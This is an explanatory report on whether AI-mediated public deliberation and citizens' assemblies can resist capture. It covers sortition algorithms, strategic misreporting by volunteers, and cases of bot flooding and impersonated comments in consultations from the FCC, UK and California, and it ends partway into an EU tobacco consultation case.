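# Can AI-Mediated Public Deliberation Resist Capture and Manipulation?

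## What AI-mediated public deliberation is and who might try to capture it

AI-mediated public deliberation is a process in which people discuss or comment on a public question and an AI system sorts their comments, summarizes them or drafts a statement of their collective view. Governments have used it on wildfire recovery, county planning and the regulation of online platforms, mostly because it lets them take in more comments than their staff could read. The product is often a group statement, a text that presents a position as the participants' joint view. Officials may act on that text, so some people will want to distort it. Manipulation changes the reported view by deception, for instance through fake participants, insincere votes or instructions to the AI system hidden in a comment. Capture is lasting control by one interest over a process that should represent the public. It can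 come from outsiders or from the people who run the process.

### From invitation to plan in Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green, ran one of the largest processes of this kind in the United States. The county had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025, and the local chamber of commerce projects 233,000 by 2050. According to the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), some 40 local leaders met for a planning workshop in the summer of 2023. During 2024, their number grew to around 100, and they split into eight volunteer groups on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health. The county government was the convener, the body that commissions a process, sets the question, invites people and receives the result. A consultancy called InnoEngine did much of the organizing.

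Before any website opened, clergy, teachers, business owners and heads of neighborhood associations began recruiting the wider public through living-room conversations around the county, according to Lukensmeyer in *Democracy in Practice* (2026). From 14 February to 17 March 2025, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer a single open question about what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. People submitted ideas anonymously and voted on each other's through Polis, an opinion-mapping tool that groups participants by how they vote on short statements. The published results, *We Asked. You answered*, report that 7,890 residents weighed in 1,034,868 times, or about 131 times each.

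After voting closed, an AI tool called Sensemaker sorted roughly 4,000 ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured how much agreement each idea had, and produced a web report. Jigsaw, a Google technology unit, had built the tool on Google's Gemini models. The eight volunteer groups then read the public's input alongside their own notes and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine merged these into nine priority initiatives with guidance from a steering committee, and the finished plan went to the county's governing body on April 30, 2026.

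Most processes of this kind go through recruitment, a question, contributions, grouping or voting, AI drafting, a report and a decision. In Bowling Green, what happened between the AI's report and the final plan deserves as much attention as the AI. About a hundred volunteers and a consultancy turned a million votes into nine initiatives, and many of those volunteers had joined before the public was asked anything. The county's timeline lists no ratification, in which participants vote on whether the text represents them. The initiatives include a larger convention center and hotel and a coordinated regional brand. Residents may well have wanted both, and anyone who doubts it can at least trace how the published results led to the plan.

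### Four formats

An open consultation invites everybody to comment and uses whatever comments it receives. In 2026, California used its Engaged California program to ask residents how AI was affecting their work and what the state should do about it. Opinion-mapping tools, such as Polis, which Bowling Green used, also let participants vote on each other's statements. A minipublic is a small body of citizens chosen to mirror the population, usually by sortition, a lottery balanced by traits such as age, sex and region. Fort Collins, Colorado, used one when it drew 20 residents to recommend a use for a disputed 165-acre stadium site. An AI mediator is the most involved in the substance, because it writes the group statement itself. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's experimental Habermas Machine, which drafts a common position from people's written opinions and revises it after their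 critiques.

Conveners combine these formats. California followed its questionnaire with small online discussions, and the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you* describes a lottery for seats among respondents who had expressed interest. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a related idea that falls outside the definition, a public platform where AI agents, each set up from one person's views, deliberate in that person's absence. This is delegation to a representative, and it has the old problem that people don't make the decisions themselves.

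### Fishkin's trilemma

Most of the enthusiasm for AI here rests on an argument by James Fishkin, the political scientist behind deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and answers again. Fishkin holds that three democratic goals pull against one another. Participation means that as many people as possible take part. Equality means that each person's voice counts the same. Deliberation means that people think the question through, with the arguments in front of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, go through what each familiar format secures:

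| Format | Secures | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale voting | Participation, equality | Deliberation |
| Online discussion forums | Participation, deliberation | Equality, through unequal access or organized interests |
| Deliberative polls | Equality, deliberation | Participation |

Cost explains much of this. A citizens' assembly typically seats 50 to 200 people, and even well-funded deliberative polls stop at a few hundred, because each added group needs facilitators and each added participant must be recruited and paid. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that language models lower the cost of three tasks: prompting people to reflect before they post, condensing thousands of contributions, and keeping discussion civil. For these tasks, each added participant then requires more computation instead of more staff time,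 and the price of the computation needed to do a task at a given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year.

Results so far are more modest. In March 2024 Taiwan held an online deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information. Software managed speaking time, encouraged quiet members and transcribed the discussion. Audrey Tang, then the country's digital minister, has described small language models combining ideas from the separate rooms, which Tang says usually takes human facilitators a week. AI saved labor, but 447 people attended, about as many as a deliberative poll reaches without it. Bowling Green reached nearly 8,000 people, but in less depth, since they exchanged short statements and votes. Tessler and colleagues make the same criticism of opinion-mapping tools in general, saying they can miss the reasoning behind a position.

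Deliberation is also limited by the time people have to think about a subject like land use, and cheaper computation doesn't change that. An AI mediator can read ten thousand opinions, but people still have to form them. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that AI should make information easier to reach without trying to speed up the thinking. The models that let a county digest 4,000 ideas also let one person write 4,000 of them, which undermines equality, already the hardest goal for open forums to meet.

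### What makes a result legitimate

An outcome is legitimate when people who dislike it still have reason to accept it. Those reasons come from who takes part, how fairly the process runs, and how good the result is. Theorists of deliberation call this the "input-throughput-output" chain, a phrase Weinberg (2026) uses in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*.

A process can do well on one of these and badly on another. Taiwan took unusual care over who took part. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that the organizers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, received 1,760 valid responses, and selected participants from those to match the population by sex, age and region. Yet fewer than one in a hundred messages led to a valid response, and the people who came were not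 typical. About 88 percent had a college degree or more, and the ministry does not list education among the traits it balanced. Some 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for their work, although the organizers had aimed for 53.6 percent, the share among the country's employees. Turnout figures also depend on which population they are measured against. Lukensmeyer puts Bowling Green's turnout at roughly 10 percent of the community, but it was about 5 percent of the whole county, which was invited.

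Whether a deliberation is run fairly depends mostly on whether participants can recognize their own views in the output. Weinberg imagines a resident who spends an hour writing about the city budget, then reads an AI summary describing a consensus the resident never joined. That person has good reason to think the process failed, however well the participants were recruited. The result also has to be sound, and someone has to act on it. California's governor ordered departments to incorporate the findings on AI "to the extent practicable", which commits them to little.

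Researchers also use the word "legitimacy" to mean whether people actually accept an outcome, which surveys can measure. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that citizens more readily accept even unfavorable decisions when they believe the process was fair and inclusive. But people can still believe a process was fair when undetected manipulation has made it unfair, so high acceptance does not prove that the process was free of manipulation.

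### Four adversaries, sorted by access

What an adversary can do depends less on motive than on which parts of the process they can reach.

Outsiders who pose as participants need access only to the sign-up page. They can run fake accounts (several identities under one person's control, called "sybils" in the technical literature) or flood a consultation with enough contributions to shift the apparent balance of opinion. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* describes the ideas submitted in Bowling Green as anonymous and the invitation as open to anybody who spent time in the county. Those terms made it easy to enter and hard to check who was taking part. They may suit a friendly conversation about 2050, but they would be much less suitable for a fight over a casino license. Random invitation prevents most of this infiltration, because an infiltrator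 cannot choose to be invited, but it protects only the seats filled by lottery. Taiwan's organizers also recruited about 50 digital-industry professionals by sending the questionnaire link to companies and through social networks, for an event that asked, among other things, whether platforms should regulate themselves. They did this openly, to get expertise, and placed the professionals in separate groups, but it still created a way in that bypassed the lottery.

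Real participants who act strategically are entitled to take part but misrepresent their views. They can vote down statements they agree with so that a rival camp looks isolated, or exaggerate how strongly they feel. Tessler and colleagues note that a system which adds up the strength of people's preferences may reward dramatic overstatement. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, which limits how much one person's exaggeration can affect the result, though people can game rankings too. Tactical voting is lawful and ordinary in elections, which only have to pick a winner. It is manipulation here because a group statement is supposed to report what people think.

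The convener can steer a deliberation openly, because it words the question, decides whom to invite, and chooses what to do with the answers, sometimes after seeing them. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes an earlier round, on government efficiency, that drew 2,477 comments. Staff had planned to rank the most popular solutions, but the comments were too tangled to count, so they sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. Researchers built the categories by hand from a random sample, and a language model applied them to the rest, occasionally attaching all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not place. The switch was probably right, but the convener made it alone, and it affected what the public would learn.

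The 2026 round raises a similar question. Its questionnaire was about AI and work, and Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 2,700 people took part. In October the governor announced three leading themes: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's resource needs, and rules for safe use (Newsroom America, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). None of the three is about jobs. Participants may have wanted to talk about other things, or the live discussions may have moved the agenda. But the head of the office that ran the program reports directly to the governor, whose policies the findings are meant to inform, and the announced themes alone don't show which explanation is right. The office's practices offer some protection. It keeps its prompts under version control, and its product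 lead told Government Technology, for *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, that opening the data, code and method to outsiders is a "key principle".

The last potential captor is the maker of the software or the model, which can influence every process that runs on the product. In Bowling Green, according to PBS, Google's Jigsaw approached the county with Sensemaker already developed. Google has no obvious stake in where Warren County puts its roads, but in a consultation on AI regulation, the company whose model sorts the comments may be one of the companies the comments are about. Capture could also happen without anyone planning it. Weinberg worries less about plots than about procurement, where public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications, waive their rights to audit the algorithm or use them poorly, and end up depending on a supplier that can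 change the system's behavior on its own.

These positions can overlap. A company that uses its own platform and model to consult the public about its own product has the access of both the convener and the maker. Capture doesn't require deception, since a convener can capture the process by openly seating the same allies every time. Manipulation can also happen without capture, as when a prankster floods a single consultation.

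### When organizing people is fair

When a union urges its members to answer a consultation, or a company writes to its customers, the people who respond are real and may hold exactly the views they send in. Many people hear about a consultation only because an organization they belong to told them. Warren County relied on the same mechanism when it sent clergy and business owners into living rooms. Treating organized responses as suspect would silence many people who have no other way to take part.

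The opposing argument is that resources are unequal. Tessler and colleagues point out that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate even structured forms of public input. Some campaigns also border on deception even when every participant is real. An employer may pressure its staff to respond, or a sponsor may hide behind a citizens' group, which is astroturfing, an organized campaign made to look like spontaneous public feeling. Industry-funded campaigns in consultations on tobacco packaging have been accused of this. The line between persuasion and astroturfing is disputed, and disclosing who paid for a campaign and who wrote the text settles only part of the dispute. Even with disclosure, a group member who signs a template letter without reading it may have no real opinion on the matter.

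Whether an organized group's numbers distort the result depends on how those numbers are used. In Fort Collins, one of the groups that had fought over the stadium site disliked the assembly's mixed-use plan and collected enough signatures to put its own single-use plan on the ballot. The city council also put the assembly's plan on the ballot, and voters backed it. Nobody needed to discount the petitioners, since each had one vote, like everyone else in the city. An open consultation has no such correction. If 3,000 of its 4,000 responses come from one union's members, it would be wrong to delete them, but also wrong to report that 75 percent of the public agrees with the union.

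## What citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls show about resisting pressure

A union can pack an open consultation with its members, but it can't do the same to a citizens' assembly, because everyone who takes part must first be randomly invited. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls have run for decades with human facilitators and note-takers, so their record is a fair standard for AI-mediated deliberation. It shows how much pressure a careful process withstands without AI. The computer scientist Procaccia, in *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, compares an assembly to a legislature whose members have agreed not to seek another term, and argues that assembly members owe nothing to parties or outside interests. That describes well how members get their seats, but pressure can also affect who volunteers and what members hear in the assembly.

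### Two-stage sortition

Most people decline invitations to citizens' assemblies, so organizers can't simply draw a panel at random from the population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the two-stage process organizers use instead. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Average response rates are typically between 2 and 5 percent, so the pool is a small and unusual minority, with too many college graduates, among other groups. Software then draws the panel from the pool at random, within quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of people with each trait. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women.

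A small, keen group can be heavily overrepresented among volunteers if its members accept invitations more often than other people. Suppose a faction makes up 1 percent of the population and all its members accept, while everyone else accepts 4 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 invitations, 100 go to the faction and produce 100 volunteers, and the other 9,900 produce 396. The faction makes up 100 of the 496 people in the volunteer pool, or about 20 percent. In general, if *f* is the faction's share of the population, *a* its acceptance rate and *b* everyone else's, its share of the pool is *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

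Real factions are less disciplined than this. If only 20 percent of the faction's members accepted, its share of the pool would fall to about 5 percent. Raising everyone else's acceptance rate from 4 to 20 percent would have the same effect, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. Paying members and covering their childcare therefore help protect against capture, if doing so brings in people who would otherwise have declined.

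Random invitation also limits how far a faction can inflate its share of participants, while a website open to anyone does not. If everyone else accepts at a rate of 4 percent, a faction's share of participants can be at most 25 times its share of the population, even if every member it has invited accepts.

### What demographic balancing corrects

Quotas reduce the faction's advantage only if its members differ from the public on a trait that the organizers balance. If the faction has the same mix of ages, sexes and regions as everyone else, quotas on those traits leave it with about 20 seats on a 100-person panel.

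Now suppose that all the faction's members are over 65, that people over 65 are 20 percent of the population, and that the organizers reserve 20 seats for them. The same 10,000 invitations produce 176 volunteers over 65, of whom 100 belong to the faction, so it can expect about 11 of those 20 seats. That is fewer than the 20 it could expect without the age quota, but still 11 times its share of the population. Organizers can also set quotas on opinion, which would cut the faction to one seat, its proportional share, if its members describe their views honestly.

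| How the organizers balance the panel | Faction's expected seats out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No balancing | 20 |
| By age, faction has the same age mix as the public | 20 |
| By age, faction is entirely over 65 | 11 |
| By opinion, faction answers honestly | 1 |

Taiwan's deliberative poll overrepresented graduates. Adding quotas helps correct such imbalances, but each one makes a valid panel harder to find, and organizers can only balance traits they have thought to ask about.

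### Making the draw fair

Quotas also prevent volunteers from all having the same chance of selection, because people from groups that seldom volunteer need a better chance than people from groups that volunteer often. Until a few years ago, selection software handled this crudely. LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation in the UK used, filled seats one at a time and left some volunteers with almost no chance. In one pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 seats, an equal chance would have been 6.4 percent, but LEGACY gave the least favored volunteer at most 0.03 percent. People with several traits that were common in the pool did worst, and they would probably have done badly in any pool drawn for the same assembly.

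Flanigan and colleagues replaced it with LEXIMIN, which picks a whole panel by lottery from panels that meet the quotas. It sets the lottery's odds to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same pool, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent. Across ten real panels, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26 and 65 percent of the chance they would have had if everyone's chances were equal.

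Another advantage of a lottery over whole panels is that organizers can hold it in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they converted LEXIMIN's output into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and used lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel's number. Volunteers could count how many of the 1,000 panels included them. It would have been difficult for an organizer to slip an ally onto the panel at this stage. But the public cannot tell from the draw whether the organizers chose sensible quotas or whether volunteers told the truth about themselves.

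### Volunteers who misreport their traits

Organizers usually have to take people's word for their traits, and Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, show how much lying can raise a volunteer's chance of selection. In their example, a ten-person panel on climate policy reserves eight seats for people more concerned about climate change and two for people less concerned, to match the population. Of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and 4 are less concerned, a split taken from a real panel. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has about an 8 percent chance of selection (8 in 96). If that volunteer claims to be less concerned, they become one of five people competing for two seats, and their chance rises to 40 percent. If they are selected, less concerned people lose one of the two seats reserved for them.

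No selection method can remove this incentive. As long as some groups volunteer less than others, a representative panel has to give their members better odds, so other people can gain by pretending to belong. The choice of software affects how much they gain, and LEXIMIN does little to limit it because it raises the lowest chances of selection without capping the highest. If a volunteer claims a combination of traits that nobody else in the pool has, the quotas may allow many others to be seated only alongside that volunteer. LEXIMIN can then put that volunteer on every panel. In the worst case, a single liar is certain to be selected however large the pool, and a coalition can take nearly half the seats.

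The worst case is a mathematical construction, so the researchers also tested simpler lies on data from eight real panels. One strategy was to claim, for every trait, the answer most underrepresented in the pool compared with the population. A volunteer could do this without access to the software, using only a rough idea of who tends to volunteer. LEXIMIN remained highly vulnerable to this strategy even when the researchers enlarged the pool by copying it several times. Methods that penalize high chances of selection became much safer as the pool grew, but in all eight panels they gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected.

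Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both faults with an algorithm called Goldilocks. It looks for the lottery that minimizes

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

The first term discourages giving any volunteer too high a chance of selection, and the second discourages too low a chance. On seven of nine real panels, both the highest and the lowest chance came within 10 percent of the best that any algorithm could achieve. In theory, if liars make up a fixed fraction of the pool, the most that one of them can gain under Goldilocks shrinks as the pool grows, which is not true of LEXIMIN. But that guarantee requires several volunteers with each combination of traits, and real pools often have fewer. In four of the nine panels, the quotas were so tight that at least one particular volunteer was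 certain to be selected under any algorithm.

The newest approach, from *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026), makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Organizers could in principle do this by drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but that would take far too long. The algorithm reaches the same result faster, and it succeeded on 78 of 86 real lotteries. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, it limits the gains from misreporting as well as any method can. It also makes the panel as hard as possible to predict, which should make it harder to bribe members in advance. But some volunteers again have a very low chance of being selected, though not as low as under LEGACY.

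De Azevedo and Gölz also tested what happens to traits for which organizers set no quotas. They removed one category of quotas at a time, such as age, and checked how often the panels met those quotas anyway. Their method did so more often than the standard implementations of LEXIMIN and Goldilocks, which never met the missing quotas for a fair number of traits. The choice of software can therefore affect how likely a panel is to be balanced on a trait without a quota, but only a quota guarantees that balance.

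How often people lie is much less certain than how much they could gain by lying. Baharav and Flanigan have only anecdotes from people who run assemblies. These organizers report that some volunteers falsely claim to belong to marginalized groups, especially when the claim is hard to check, but that they act alone. Baharav and Flanigan expect that this could change if assemblies gain political power.

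None of these algorithms stops the honest faction in the earlier example, because they all take the pool as given. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) describes a further problem: panelists often withdraw at the last minute, which upsets both the size and the balance of the panel. Members of a committed faction are presumably the least likely to drop out.

### What deliberation did to opinions in America in One Room

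A well-chosen panel can still be misled once it meets. The most detailed evidence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13, with trained moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

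The researchers classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On these, a majority of each party had started on the opposite side from the other, with at least 15 percent of each party at the far end of that side. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were significantly closer on 20 of the 26, while the control group hardly moved. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and support for letting immigrants brought illegally as children stay in the country rose from 36 to 61 percent.

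The parties sometimes moved closer without meeting in the middle. Democrats' opposition to admitting fewer refugees grew from 58 to 75 percent, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap did not narrow.

These shifts could come from weighing the arguments or from group dynamics. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean, because members hear more arguments for that side and want to fit in. Deliberative polls try to prevent both causes. Organizers assign people to groups at random, provide arguments for and against each proposal, and avoid any show of hands. Participants give their final views only in a confidential questionnaire. The parties mostly moved closer together,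 so the weekend did not push each side further in the direction it already leaned.

The averages for the whole sample are less reassuring. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative:

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
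| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants started slightly left of the midpoint in all five areas and moved further left in four, as Sunstein's theory would predict. The economy was a large exception, because Democrats abandoned some of their party's most ambitious plans for redistribution. Good arguments could also have produced this pattern, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right or whether a few confident people led the rest. Testing for such influence would require comparing the small groups and checking whether quieter members moved toward the views of those who talked most.

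Most of the change in policy views had faded ten months later, and the lasting effect seems to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, which is a reasonable defense if officials act on the results soon. The difference in voting intentions is harder to explain. A year after the event, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely and had more confidence in their own opinions.

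Part of the gap may have existed from the start, because participants were better educated and slightly more liberal than the control group. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting each participant's vote from their earlier traits and opinions. Participants with moderate views still chose Biden more often than predicted. This surprising result comes from a single event and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, political parties would have a strong reason to try to influence such weekends.

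### Who sets the agenda and picks the experts

A process that can cut support for a policy by 31 points in four days gives a lot of power to whoever writes the briefing materials. In Dallas, the organizers took most of their five subjects from an earlier survey of what the public wanted to hear about, and chose proposals that candidates from both parties or other policymakers were already debating. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the materials for balance. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is good evidence against clumsy steering, but participants may not notice a skilled moderator's influence, and they cannot notice the absence of an argument they have never heard. Fishkin directs the Stanford center that promotes his method, so an evaluation by outsiders would be more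 convincing.

Deliberative polls avoid the risk that someone will slant the group's statement, because they don't ask participants to agree on one. Citizens' assemblies usually produce recommendations, and the people who help write those recommendations have more influence.

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, shows how much an organizer's choices can shape an assembly. The government asked 150 citizens how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The question presupposed the target, which left members who doubted it little room to challenge it. A governance committee planned the sessions and arranged for experts to speak. One of its two chairs, Laurence Tubiana, had been France's climate ambassador during the Paris Agreement negotiations and ran a foundation that funds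 climate campaigns. Critics could fairly ask whether a committee she co-chaired would give skeptics of climate regulation an equal hearing.

The organizers answered that the committee ran the process while the citizens decided what to propose. Members drawn by lot joined the committee for each session, outside guarantors monitored the convention's independence, and the public could follow the plenary sessions online. The results partly support the organizers' answer, since members could evidently refuse what specialists offered them. They adopted 149 proposals but voted down a 28-hour working week, and they did not call for a higher carbon tax, although many economists recommend one. It is harder to know what they would have proposed if they had heard from different specialists or had been free to question the target.

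The European Commission's citizens' panels raise a similar concern about drafting. Facilitators record and sort what each small group says, and the organizers' staff merge the groups' ideas into a list that everyone votes on. Critics who attended the 2023 panel on virtual worlds complained that its recommendations were very friendly to business, including calls for close cooperation with the private sector. The participants may have wanted this, and they voted on the final list, but such a vote only lets people reject what is on the list. A participant whose idea disappeared during the merging would need the facilitators' notes to find out why.

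## Flooding and impersonation in public consultations

Sortition limits the share of seats a faction can expect in an assembly, but nothing limits a faction's share of the comments in an open consultation. Anyone can comment, and few agencies check whether the name on a comment belongs to the person who sent it. This makes consultations vulnerable to flooding and to impersonation, which means submitting comments under real people's names without their consent.

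Flooding and impersonation are older than today's language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. The New York Attorney General's office found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A group funded by large broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal, at a cost of roughly 50 cents each. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms fabricated people's consent. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million comments under invented names. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three of the marketing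 firms paid over $4 million in penalties. The commission voted 3 to 2 to repeal the rules and said it had weighed legal arguments instead of counting comments. The Attorney General's office could establish most of this because it can subpoena records, which the researchers and reporters who examined the later cases could not do.

### The UK vaping consultation, 2023

In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and restricting vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that 118,756 responses arrived in eight weeks, including 90,835 from automated programs. Officials spotted these because the data did not fit the path a person takes through the online form. Many were also duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. The department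 excluded them and analyzed the other 27,921.

The number of responses flagged as coming from bots had been public since February 2024, but their content came out only in October 2026, in a study in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, public health researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath, had obtained the flagged responses through a freedom-of-information request. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the study, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), every flagged response consisted of multiple-choice answers with no text. All but two answered the same three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting the flagged responses would have changed the apparent result from 79.6 percent in favor of the restrictions to 81.3 percent opposed.

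Press reports, including *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) and the Guardian's coverage, described the senders as artificial intelligence bots. But the study calls them bots and doesn't specify what technology produced them. Ticking the same three boxes 90,000 times would take only a short script of the kind programmers could write twenty years ago, not a language model.

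Maani and Gilmore could not check how the department sorted the responses because it refused to release metadata, such as internet addresses, under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. The lack of a check matters because the department was consulting on its own proposals and discarded three-quarters of the responses, nearly all of them hostile. Its explanation is still the most likely one. But a campaign website that let supporters send three ready-made answers with one click could leave a similar trail if it relayed many real people's answers through a few addresses. Ruling that out would require the withheld data.

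Nobody knows who sent the responses. Maani and Gilmore think the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and note the tobacco industry's history of mass submissions, but they say they can't name a source or sponsor from the evidence. The form required respondents to disclose links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did, but it had no question about links to the vaping industry. The disclosures also depended on respondents answering honestly.

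The flood had no visible effect on policy. *Young people’s perspectives on vape access and policy*, a study of teenagers in Sheffield, recounts that the UK banned disposable vapes in June 2025. The department told the Guardian that its controls had worked, but the attack was crude. The bots gave no written answers, so they could distort the percentages but not the themes that the department's software found in the written answers. Among genuine respondents, supporters led opponents by about 62 percentage points, so roughly 17,000 fake responses, about a fifth of the number sent, would have erased the lead. A patient attacker could have spread those over eight weeks and varied the answers.

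### The South Coast air district, 2025

In the California case, the messages carried real people's names. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters, to speed the switch to electric ones. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with a handful of comments on most agenda items.

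Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

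The district's staff were the first to suspect a problem with the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

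Three denials show that somebody sent comments without permission, or at least that some people did not remember giving it, but they reveal very little about the other 20,000. Even if the five who answered were a random sample of all the senders, the true share of unauthorized emails could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because people who find their name on a letter they never wrote may be more likely to answer, or may ignore the inquiry as a scam.

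CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it sells AI tools for personalizing messages. He says the company contacted over half a million people in the region from its own database. That is one email for every 25 people contacted, a plausible rate for a real campaign, so the figure doesn't help either side much. Klink says the campaign educated residents about costs that the district had failed to explain and made it easy for them to reach the board. The headline on the reprint calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The complaint doesn't depend on the answer, because sending a comment in someone's name without their consent is fraudulent with or without AI.

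The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink credited CiviClick with making "the ultimate difference", though he did so in a sponsored article and had every reason to advertise success. The board was also under plenty of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, more than 200 people testified for and against them, and on the day of the vote the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members then voted 7 to 4 to look at weaker versions, citing the cost to property owners and the strain on the power grid. The board might well have acted the same way without the emails.

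The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate the South Coast campaign. The officials also pointed to emails sent to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator through another platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle had confirmed that at least ten of those were sent without the named person's consent. Takemura found that no formal investigation of the South Coast campaign had begun that month. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district still hadn't concluded by the summer that AI wrote the comments, and was considering requiring human verification for every submission. A state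 senator, Christopher Cabaldon, introduced a bill that would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but it wouldn't address forged emails typed by a person.

The easiest check in any of these cases took place in North Carolina, where CiviClick's emails supported a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners wrote back to their constituents, who did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

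### The EU tobacco consultation, 2026

In 2026, the European Commission asked the public to comment on its revision of the laws on tobacco products and advertising. It received about 80,000 responses, whereas 97 percent of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch investigative program Pointer and the Dutch broadcaster NOS looked into why this one drew so many.

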